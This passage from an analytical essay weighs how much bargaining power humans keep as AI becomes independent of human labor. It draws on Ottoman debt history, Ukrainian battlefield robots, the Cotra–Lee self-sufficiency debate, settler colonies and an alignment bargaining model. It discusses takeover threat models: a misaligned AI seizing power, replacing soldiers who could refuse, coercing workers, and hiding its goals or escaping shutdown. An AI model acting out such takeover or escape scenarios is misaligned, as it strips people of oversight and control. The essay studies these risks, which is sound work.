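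Lausanne also left the debt in place, but Turkey no longer owed all of it. The *Lausanne Peace Treaty Part II Financial Clauses* divided the annual payments among the states that now held Ottoman territory, mainly in proportion to the revenue each territory had produced in 1910–12. By Lynch's account, Turkey's share was about 65 percent. The treaty freed it from liability for the other states' shares.

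The bondholders' council remained in place to calculate the shares and receive the money. If one of the other states failed to offer good enough security, the League of Nations could have an international body collect that state's revenues, but the treaty gave the League no such power over Turkey. Foreigners could still demand payment from the Turkish government, but they had lost the right to sell its salt and collect its taxes themselves.

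That difference mattered when Turkey stopped making full payments. In 1928 it had agreed to annual payments that would rise from about $8.8 million in 1929 to $15 million in 1952. It made the first one, and then the Depression cut the prices of its main exports by about half. Pamuk writes that Turkey stopped paying and asked for a new settlement, while Lynch reports that it paid a third of what it owed in 1930. Lynch warned that the information he had from the Turkish government was too unclear for all his figures to be trusted. Either way, unlike after the default of 1875–76, no foreign administrators arrived. Many other countries were also defaulting, and Turkey had recently shown how dangerous it could be to send troops there.

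In 1933 the bondholders instead accepted new bonds worth about 8.6 million gold liras in place of obligations of about 107.5 million. Annual payments fell by more than half. From 1936 Turkey paid half of the interest in its own currency, for the bondholders to spend on Turkish goods, and from 1938 it paid all the interest that way. In 1940, the year Germany conquered France, Turkey suspended payments and stopped recognizing the bondholders' council. In 1943 it announced that it would buy back the remaining bonds, whether or not their owners agreed, and it made the final payment in 1954.

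The war therefore ended foreign control of tax collection within a few years, but Turkey was still paying off Ottoman loans a generation later. Turkey got rid of most of the debt through default and bargaining during the Great Depression and the Second World War. The victory of 1922 probably helped by making collection by force unlikely.

### China's treaties of 1943

In January 1943, during its 1937 to 1945 war with Japan, China ended the legal privileges of its allies Britain and the United States. Both countries signed treaties giving up their citizens' exemption from Chinese courts and their rights in the foreign-run districts of Chinese cities.

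China's allies wanted it to keep fighting because it was tying down hundreds of thousands of Japanese soldiers who could otherwise have fought them. China had leverage because it could withhold that help by making a separate peace. It would have had very little if its allies could have defeated Japan just as easily without it. The allies also lost little by giving up their privileges in China, since Japan had occupied Shanghai and most of the other cities where those privileges had mattered. Refusing would have looked bad, because Japan was making similar promises to the Chinese government it had set up in Nanjing.

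The concession had limits, and Britain kept Hong Kong. In May 1943 China agreed that American soldiers in China would answer only to American military courts, which restored a version of the old privilege for the foreigners most likely to be in the country. China was not fighting the war to win a treaty with Britain, and more than ten million Chinese people died in it.

### War against an AI

An AI that fought with machines would not need anyone's permission to go to war. In the Chanak crisis of 1922, the British cabinet had to ask for troops, and Canada could decline. If robots could have done what Greek soldiers had failed to do, the cabinet could have sent more of them without the support of Mackenzie King or the Daily Mail. Turkey only had to convince people in Britain that the straits were not worth a war. Against robots, it might still have won, but it would have had to destroy them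 faster than Britain could build them.

An AI that held most of the world's productive assets would also have more at stake. Britain gave up very little by backing down, and the Greek soldiers who survived went home to Greece. The AI might have nowhere to withdraw to and would be fighting for everything it had, so it would probably accept far higher losses than a government defending a small garrison overseas.

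In Mohseni's bargaining model, the damage people can do matters only as a fraction of what the AI can produce. If the AI's output doubled every year, damage equal to 20 percent of its output today would equal only about 0.6 percent of its output in five years. By contrast, when Turkey faced Britain in the early 1920s, the British economy was shrinking and the government was cutting its army.

People could also lose more than the AI in a war, because an AI can restart from copies kept in many places, but people who are killed cannot be brought back. Anatolian peasants could feed Kemal's army because Britain did not run their farms. If an AI ran the power grid, the water supply and most food production, people who attacked those systems would be destroying what they needed to live. An AI that did not care about them could also cut off their supplies without attacking them. The threat of damage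 might deter an AI from starting a conflict, but it does not mean that people would be likely to win one.

People might have better prospects if several AI systems were fighting each other. One of them might then offer people good terms to join its side, as Britain and the United States did with China. But it would make that offer only if people made it stronger, and it might not keep its promises after the war.

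### Armed forces still need people

In 2026 no country can fight a large war without people. The United States has about 1.3 million on active duty. Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, has gone further than most countries in replacing them on the battlefield. In February, *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) described a front line increasingly held by machines.

The use of ground robots has grown especially fast. The Ukrainian military's tracking system recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that one regiment now uses robots for up to 90 percent of its deliveries. In one case, six robots failed to reach a soldier trapped near Russian positions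 for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back alive. A commander could hardly have sent seven human rescue teams along the same route.

In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot missions are for supply or evacuation, and 2 percent are for combat. Robots sometimes attack without soldiers nearby. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat put a robot with a machine gun ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot opened fire.

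Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said that infantry now does only a tenth of the tasks it did before drones became widespread. But the report notes that robots have trouble with physical obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can. The robots also rely on mechanics, who prepare them in workshops near the front, and on operators, who steer them from a command center with handheld controllers.

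An army that loses its robots may have to go back to using people. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots that year and that the losses were forcing Russia to send soldiers and armored vehicles on supply runs. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's own count was only 3,213 since 2022, so the larger figure needs some caution. Perhaps many of the robots hit were still usable. Either way, Russia evidently still had soldiers to send, while an army that had completely automated its supply lines and dismissed its drivers would have none to send.

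So far, robots have moved many people out of the most dangerous places, but those people still take part in the war. A robot operator can refuse an order, much as an infantryman can.

### When soldiers refuse orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people's ability to refuse to cooperate has been one of the most important limits on power, even for dictators. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and everyone else a leader relies on, the leader could replace them with systems loyal to one person.

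They do not think AI systems would have this kind of loyalty by default, since there would be pressure to make them obey the law. But leaders could push for it, sometimes openly. In one scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems across the government will put the president's orders first, and goes ahead despite resignations and a media outcry. In another, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state but never makes clear which comes first, so they sometimes follow illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

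Soldiers have sometimes refused orders. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop France from giving up Algeria. Many of the conscripts there heard President de Gaulle's appeal on their radios and refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within a week. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A general later testified that Yoon told him to have the lawmakers dragged out and that he did not do it. The lawmakers stayed and voted to end martial law.

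But soldiers do not refuse orders often enough for anyone to rely on it. They obeyed orders to shell Iran's parliament in 1908 and to fire on the crowd in Chengdu in 1911. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and the troops went in. One general can be replaced as easily as one Ottoman clerk, so refusal works best when many soldiers refuse together. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose 2014 book on coups Davidson and colleagues cite, argues that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. If he is right, some coups failed less because of the soldiers' conscience than because they were unsure what other soldiers would do, and robots that took orders from one source would have neither conscience nor that uncertainty.

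Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use AI to take power. They add that if the AI was secretly misaligned, it might later take power from the people it had helped. As long as an AI acting on its own needed soldiers, they could refuse to help it, just as they could refuse a human plotter, so it would have the same reason to replace them. Governments could train military robots to refuse illegal orders, but this would help only if the training worked, and if the AI was misaligned, its training would already have failed.

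Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. Soldiers' refusal to take part could therefore stop protecting people long before robots could replace every soldier. For now, a plotter who wanted to occupy a parliament would need human infantry to clear the building.

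## How long AI will need people

Soldiers are only a small part of the workforce that AI depends on. People also repair power lines, replace failed parts in data centers and make new chips. An AI that killed or drove away these people too early would soon stop running for lack of power and working hardware.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed watching for the point at which AI would stop needing people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that, together with its supporting machinery, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

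Human leverage could outlast the arrival of self-sufficient AI. An AI that could barely survive alone might lose 90 percent of its output if people stopped cooperating. In Mohseni's bargaining model, its independence, θ, would then be only 0.1, and people could still get a good deal by withholding their work. Human leverage could also disappear long before AI became self-sufficient, if the people it needed were easy to replace.

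### What AI would have to do for itself

Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would need robots to run and repair the power stations, the grid and the data centers. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but once those savings ran out they would need more hardware. Cotra's list includes mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centers and power stations. Over longer periods, the systems would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, and protect themselves against solar storms.

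Cotra's definition depends on which jobs AI is actually doing, not just which jobs it could do. If people were still maintaining the power stations when they died, the power might fail before AI could build enough robots, even if it had the ability to do all the work. She expects AI to take over these jobs soon after it is able to, because the companies that make AI and chips will be in a hurry to automate. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

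### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about self-driving cars, thinks Cotra's dates are much too early. The two debated the question later in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never arrive. He would not be surprised if AI became intelligent enough to be self-sufficient within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about machines and factories.

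Lee has been too optimistic about robots before. About six years earlier, he watched small robots deliver lunches at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

### Robot brains and robot hands

Lee doubts that anyone has built a robot hand that comes close to a human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up fragile things without crushing them. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI should make existing robots more useful.

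General-purpose AI models are getting better at controlling robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test that the company XDOF ran on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

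Other measurements show the same pattern of fast progress from a low starting point. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best software completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months, after rising only 8 points in the previous year. Speed is still a problem. Williams reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that the first Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is too slow for most jobs.

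Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test of how well general models can control a whole humanoid body in simulation. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano and fitted every part onto a cart on a conveyor. But the models together got only 5 dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

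According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind's November result came from a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. The test was a proof of concept for one narrow job, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line. A robot that fails once in 25 attempts still needs someone nearby to correct its mistakes.

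Robots' hands remain a weakness. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for an earlier DeepMind model. A robot with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. A different robot with simple grippers succeeded at about 74 percent of general pick-and-place work and 90 percent of precise insertions. Because the tasks differed, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the fingers and how much from the software controlling them.

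### Repairs and production

None of these tests measured how long a robot lasts, which worries Lee at least as much as its hands. A person can work for decades and heal from a cut finger, but a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) puts the battery life of current humanoids at 90 minutes to five hours.

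Lee argues that for most jobs, a simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of the work more cheaply, as long as a person carries the parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job this way, keep a person for the rest, and then build more of the whole system.

This argument is good for predicting what companies will do while people are available and affordable, but weaker for an AI with its own goals, which might accept very high repair bills to stop depending on people. Lee himself says that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could manage with ones that broke down every week.

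Lee thinks an AI would need far more than that. After someone builds a robot with all of a person's abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion cheap and durable ones. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production were clearly doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs become predictable once production takes off, but he didn't agree that repair costs do.

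Production is already growing faster than that. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, 347 percent more than a year earlier. That rate equals 66,000 a year. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in between ten and eleven years, or in less than five if it kept growing by 347 percent a year. But growth that fast rarely lasts, and many of today's humanoids are research or showpiece machines. Their buyers may not want millions more unless the robots can do useful work.

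### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run a chip plant. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He says the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as the settings a particular machine needs. TSMC brought technicians from Taiwan to Arizona, which is some evidence for his view.

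Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it will be profitable. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. She also expects future AI to learn new tasks much as a capable person would, by reading textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profits because he assumes chip plants have already automated most of their routine work.

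Lee's thought experiment puts the AI at a disadvantage by having everybody vanish at once. An AI that had worked beside those technicians for ten years would have seen many of the faults they knew how to fix. How much it had learned would depend on how much of their work it could observe.

Cotra can also imagine AI becoming self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Very intelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that took decades to develop. He points out that engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, yet nobody is close to building a bird. The robot tests of 2026 provide almost no evidence about whether AI could develop such self-copying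 machines. The possibility that it could makes an early date for self-sufficiency harder to rule out, and a shortage of humanoid robots would not prove that AI still needed people.

### AI that does AI research

AI has replaced far more intellectual work than physical work, especially at the companies that build it. METR staff studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

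The estimate rests largely on benchmark scores, and the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

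If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who did not work on METR's assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, so better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so doubling it takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. After also accounting for researchers finding the easiest ideas first, Cotra estimates that AI has multiplied research labor by about ten, though this figure is very uncertain.

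Even a tenfold speed-up would not show that AI could do the research alone. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra illustrates this with farming. Farmers would probably lose well over 90 percent of their harvest without their machines, but the machines would produce nothing without farmers. Something similar may be true at Anthropic. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, removing AI would cut the pace by about 40 percent, while removing the people might cut it by 100 percent.

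Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen if people left:

| Threshold | What happens without people | Independence (θ) in Mohseni's model |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI makes some progress, however slow | Just above 0 |
| Parity | The loss is smaller than the loss from removing the AI | No fixed value |
| Supremacy | Progress speeds up | 1, the model's maximum |

When she wrote the post, Cotra thought that AI agents left to do research alone would probably get stuck within weeks. She expected them to reach adequacy within a couple of years, though she would not have been shocked to learn that they already had. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gives a chance of at least 60 percent that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor with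 no human involved.

Such an AI would still need someone to mine the quartz and repair the power lines. Cotra expects it to learn these jobs quickly, but it might know how to do almost everything before it had enough robots to do the physical work.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which people kept an AI population running by doing unskilled physical work. The workers would wear cameras to show the AI what they saw and earpieces to hear its instructions. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, but he hoped that people would not put up with it.

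Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many workers the AI would need. Cotra suggested that it might need only thousands. She pictured millions of robots, with people doing the leftover odd jobs, as in a highly automated factory where people still pick things up and put them down. Lee thought tens of millions was more likely, though he was unsure of the number. In his view, people would have to work in mines and forests, climb telephone poles and crawl through tight spaces to connect cables. Even if a robot could do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there to do the rest.

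Lee's point about geography makes a figure in the low thousands hard to believe unless the AI's supply chain is very compact. Suppose an AI relied on 100,000 mines, plants and electrical substations, and each needed one person on hand at all times. With four people sharing the shifts at each site, it would need 400,000 workers, even if most of them had little to do. But an AI could redesign its supply chain to use fewer sites, and neither Cotra nor Lee claimed to have counted the sites.

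Even if AI needs tens of millions of workers, they might have very little leverage, because each could be easy to replace. If an engineer who has spent fifteen years learning the quirks of one machine in a chip plant walks out and the machine fails, it may stand idle until somebody else works out what she knew. If the AI has the same knowledge, however, it can look through a newcomer's camera, find the fault and tell him which bolt to turn. The AI would depend on human labor as much as before, but almost anyone could supply it.

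A strike by such workers would need nearly all of them to take part. If 3 billion people could follow the AI's instructions and it needed 50 million of them, more than 98 percent would have to refuse before it ran short. If it needed 1,000, practically everyone would have to refuse. As in Mohseni's case of identical suppliers, groups of workers could undercut one another until they gained nothing from the deal. The Ottoman debt administration's clerks were easy to replace even though, unlike these workers, they had to be able to read and keep accounts.

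Workers in remote places would do somewhat better. A crew at a desert mine could stop work until replacements arrived, but that might take only days, whereas training a new engineer takes years. A union or government that controlled access to nearly all the workers could also bargain for them as a group. But organizing would be difficult because the AI could see and hear the workers through their equipment. It could also use recordings of their work to help train the robots that would replace them.

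The number of workers an AI needs matters more for whether it could keep control by force or bribery. Cotra worries that an AI that needed only thousands or hundreds of people might get by with willing helpers or coerced workers. It could house and guard a thousand people in one place, but to keep 50 million at work around the world, it would probably need the governments that police them and the farmers who feed them, who might still be able to refuse.

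So people could lose their leverage before AI becomes self-sufficient. Even if Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, most workers could lose their bargaining power a decade or more before then. Cotra also argued in her January post that AI might take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

### Measuring dependence

Better scores on robot tests do not necessarily mean that AI depends less on people. A factory could buy excellent robots and keep all its staff because it was expanding. It could also need fewer people even with mediocre robots if, as Lee suggests, it fitted its machines with bigger knobs that clumsy robot hands could turn.

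Cotra would like someone to map every step of AI production, from the power plants to TSMC's chip lines, and count the people and robots at each one. She guesses that AI now relies on tens of millions of people, and she would track how that number changes. The total could rise just because companies build more data centers, so it would also help to track workers per million chips or per gigawatt of power.

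AI that guides workers through cameras and earpieces could take away their bargaining power without reducing their number, so a headcount wouldn't show the change. Companies could instead measure how long a new technician with an AI assistant takes to match an experienced one. If that time fell from two years to two weeks, experienced technicians would have lost most of their leverage, even if robots had taken no jobs.

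Strikes and experiments can also show what happens when people stop working. The 2024 strike at Samsung suggests that its plants could run for a while without several thousand employees. A company could test this by keeping everyone out of a data center and recording how long it runs before something fails that only a person can fix. A week-long test would provide much weaker evidence than a year-long one, because many parts take months to wear out.

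For robots, Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any kind of automation that took over steps in AI production. The share of robot repairs done by other robots would be useful to both, since AI would not be self-sufficient if its robots needed human mechanics.

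Even with all these figures, it might be hard to tell when AI could first survive without people. Cotra expects a period in which people still do scattered jobs and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the figures secret. Anthropic let METR study its internal data but stopped it from publishing much of what it saw, and an estimate of how many people a company could do without would probably be at least as sensitive.

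## What could restrain AI that no longer needs people

European bondholders wanted money from Ottoman taxpayers, so they had a reason to keep those taxpayers working. Settlers in North America and Australia mainly wanted land, and the people already living on it were often in their way. Settler colonies are therefore the closest historical test of what protects people from a stronger party that has little use for them. AI would be a harder case, because the settlers were human and some of their fellow citizens objected to what they did.

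The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argued that settlers break up native societies and build a new society on the land they take. He called this a logic of elimination and distinguished it from genocide, although it has sometimes led to it. The theory fits some colonies less well than others, because settlers who were short of workers often employed the people they had dispossessed.

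### Withheld labor on Australian cattle stations

From the 1870s cattlemen took land from Aboriginal people in Australia's Northern Territory, using violence when they thought it necessary. *The ‘freeing’ of unfree labour* (Castle and Hagan, 2001) recounts that many survivors stayed to work on the new cattle stations. They knew how to find cattle in that country, and they cost the stations almost nothing. Regulations set a wage of five shillings a week, which an employer could avoid paying by supporting the worker's relatives. In 1945 a government investigator reported that only the right to quit distinguished most of these workers from slaves. Many could not quit, because the stations were remote and the police helped return runaways.

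During the Second World War, from 1942, the army and air force hired more Aboriginal people than the cattle industry did and paid them in cash. After the war, some refused to work for anyone who didn't pay wages.

In March 1966 Australia's arbitration commission granted Aboriginal stockmen equal pay, but only from December 1968. Workers walked off two stations rather than wait. That August a Gurindji leader, Vincent Lingiari, led 200 stockmen, house servants and family members off a third station, Wave Hill, owned by the British company Vesteys. In September employers agreed to pay the full rate immediately to the roughly 20 percent of workers they considered as skilled as white stockmen. The others got smaller raises.

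But the stations were already replacing their workers with equipment. New fences and wells halved the labor needed to round up cattle, and helicopters and motorbikes reduced it further. Two of the largest stations had each spent £750,000 or more on improvements by 1965, when an industry representative told the commission that they were probably working toward "a minimum of any type of labour". The investment dated from about 1959, so the strike didn't start it. By the mid-1970s it was clear that most of the jobs would not return.

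In the neighboring Kimberley region, many station managers evicted Aboriginal families when equal pay arrived. The historian Fiona Skyring (2009) argues that equal pay was not the only cause. Besides low wages, the stations had depended on very cheap leases and on elderly Aboriginal residents' government pensions, which managers often kept. The stations lost much of all three subsidies within a few years.

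The Gurindji did better with their demand for land. According to the National Archives of Australia's *The Wave Hill 'walk-off'*, they petitioned the governor-general in 1967, and their leaders toured the country. In 1975 the prime minister gave them a lease on part of their land, and in 1976 parliament passed a land rights act for the whole Northern Territory. By 1981 Aboriginal people held about 30 percent of the territory and were collecting royalties from mining companies that had little need for their labor.

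Aboriginal people made up only about 1 percent of Australia's population, so they needed support from other voters. That support had limits, and the land other Australians gave back was fairly easy for them to give up. The act covered mainly existing reserves and public land that nobody else held, and it did not let Aboriginal people claim a cattle station that belonged to someone else.

### The Cherokee in court

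Georgia wanted Cherokee land much more. The Cherokee lived by farming, had a written constitution, and held treaties in which the United States guaranteed their territory. From the late 1820s Georgia claimed authority over them, abolished their government, and set up a process for seizing their land and giving it to white citizens. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorized President Andrew Jackson to negotiate their removal to the west. The House passed it by only five votes.

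In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Jackson did not enforce it. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, he told a general that the decision was stillborn and could not make Georgia yield. Later that year South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders. Jackson then insisted that no state could annul federal law, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *The Cherokee Nation Cases (1831-1832)*. He also prepared to use troops, so he evidently thought he could coerce a state when he wanted to.

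Public opinion did help two white missionaries, whose imprisonment in Georgia had led to the court case. The state pardoned them in January 1833 after widespread criticism, but made no such concession to the Cherokee.

The Cherokee government refused to agree to removal, so in 1835 the United States signed a treaty with a dissident faction instead. In 1838 the army marched almost all the Cherokee west, and thousands died. The 1832 ruling in Worcester v. Georgia now protects tribal governments against the states, but American courts revived it only in the late twentieth century, when other people had owned most of the land for generations.

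### Would AI leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm but others have less reason to harm them. He points out that hunter-gatherers almost never threaten anyone else's goals today, so nobody needs to fight them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might have a reason to oppose them.

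One objection is that AI could harm people without hostility, as people kill wild animals when they clear a forest. Barnett replies that, unlike animals, people can negotiate agreements and might use technology to keep up with AI. He also suggests that AIs could adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents because newer models will eventually outclass them too, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.

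The history of settler colonies counts against this argument. Hunter-gatherers in northern Australia were no threat to shareholders in London, but they were driven off their land because cattle needed the grass and water. The Cherokee could negotiate, and even hired a former US attorney general as their lawyer, but they were also forced off their land. AIs might also agree to protect outdated AIs but not people.

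Mohseni accepts that people would be safe from an AI that wanted nothing they had. But an AI could make them worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. If a family spent 5 percent of its income on electricity and AI demand raised the price tenfold, the same electricity would take half its income. People who owned power stations or land would gain from higher prices, so the harm to each person would depend partly on what they owned.

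People could lose control of the future even if AI left them in comfort. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences how civilization develops. A comfortable retirement would prevent incapacitation but not disenfranchisement. Barnett would still consider that outcome good enough to make creating such AIs worthwhile.

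Economic growth could make such a retirement very cheap to provide. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, a thousandth of its output could provide everyone with today's average standard of living, assuming that land and energy did not run short. This low cost could help a great deal if the AI cared about people even a little, but an AI that did not care at all would have no reason to give them that share.

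### Property law and AI rights

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that having people and AIs accept the same law matters more than having AIs share our values. People could then live on income from what they own, as many retired people already do.

AIs might want property law for their own reasons. An AI that owned a chip factory would want protection from other AIs, and it might worry that taking human property would make its own less secure. But Georgia distributed Cherokee land by lottery and then protected the winners' titles, and this exception for one weak group did not make white citizens' property insecure.

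The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal right to own property and make contracts. An AI whose owner can shut it down at any time has a reason to hide its goals or escape. If it could openly earn money and spend it on those goals, it would have something to lose by breaking the law. Barnett supports the idea and gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it were about as capable as a person, stealing would probably get it shut down, so it could get more paperclips by earning money and buying them.

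A critic who replied to his essay argued that such an AI would still want whatever the law forbade. An AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught, might take the risk. The critic thinks human law works largely because nearly everyone, including most police officers and judges, cares about following social norms. If AIs didn't care about them, someone would have to watch all the AIs, including any that enforced the law.

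Barnett answers that people developed these norms because cheating usually failed, and that AIs facing similar problems would adopt similar norms. Another commenter noted that companies pursue their own interests ruthlessly, yet laws get useful work out of them. The critic replied that companies also lobby to change those laws, and that the people who run them need clean air like everyone else.

Giving AIs legal rights would probably restrain them best while they were roughly as capable as people and could still gain from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument, because such AIs might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. Property rights could even help an AI become independent of people, since it could legally buy the mines, factories and power stations it needed.

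Mohseni argues that AIs would keep obeying the law after people had lost their leverage only if another AI enforced it or the AIs had a built-in commitment to it. He counts such a commitment as a form of alignment, and the enforcing AI would also have to care about people. The Cherokee, for example, had the law on their side but depended on an enforcer who wanted them gone.

### When people control the AI

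If AI never has goals of its own, the people who control it would gain the leverage that everyone else loses. In a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that some political scientists see in oil states. Rulers and companies that get their income from AI have less reason to invest in people's education, health or freedom. Drago and Laine recommend spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions before that happens.

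Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, argues that even full employment would not prevent this loss of power. People might all have jobs as therapists, fitness instructors or podcasters, but nothing vital would stop if they went on strike. He thinks that to have political power, a group must be able to coordinate and must also be able to either withhold vital work or use force. Medieval peasants grew the food but could not easily organize, whereas people in an AI economy could communicate constantly but would have no vital work to withhold.

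Service workers today seem to contradict this, since most people in rich democracies already do work that a country could manage without for a week. Borretti answers that service workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dockworkers, who can still stop the economy. He admits this is hard to test, because it implies that democracy could look healthy until AI replaced the last of those workers. He also thinks institutions might keep going out of habit, perhaps long enough to get through the most dangerous period.

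People who controlled AI would probably be easier to live under than a misaligned AI. Most people care somewhat about others, and few could use more than a tiny part of a vastly larger economy for themselves, so such rulers might be willing to support everyone else. But rulers also want to stay in power, and they might see a well-educated, organized public as a threat. If the public could no longer refuse to cooperate, it would depend on the generosity of its rulers and their successors.

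### How much an AI would have to care

Mohseni represents alignment by α (alpha), the weight an AI gives to human well-being, with the remaining weight, 1 − α, going to its own goal. At α = 0 the AI pursues only its own goal, and at α = 1 it pursues only human well-being.

Consider an AI that no longer needs people and has all the bargaining power. It is deciding whether to leave them a little more land. Each unit would produce κ (kappa) for its own goal, where κ is its capability, or add m to human well-being. The AI will leave people the extra land only if αm is greater than (1 − α)κ, or in other words if

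α > κ / (κ + m).

The alignment people need is the value of m at which they are exactly as well off as before AI. Under Mohseni's formula for well-being, this value is about 0.37 times s, the productivity of resources in human hands.

| AI capability (κ) | Alignment needed if s stays at 5 | Alignment needed if s starts at 5 and grows as fast as κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
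| 100 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.35 |

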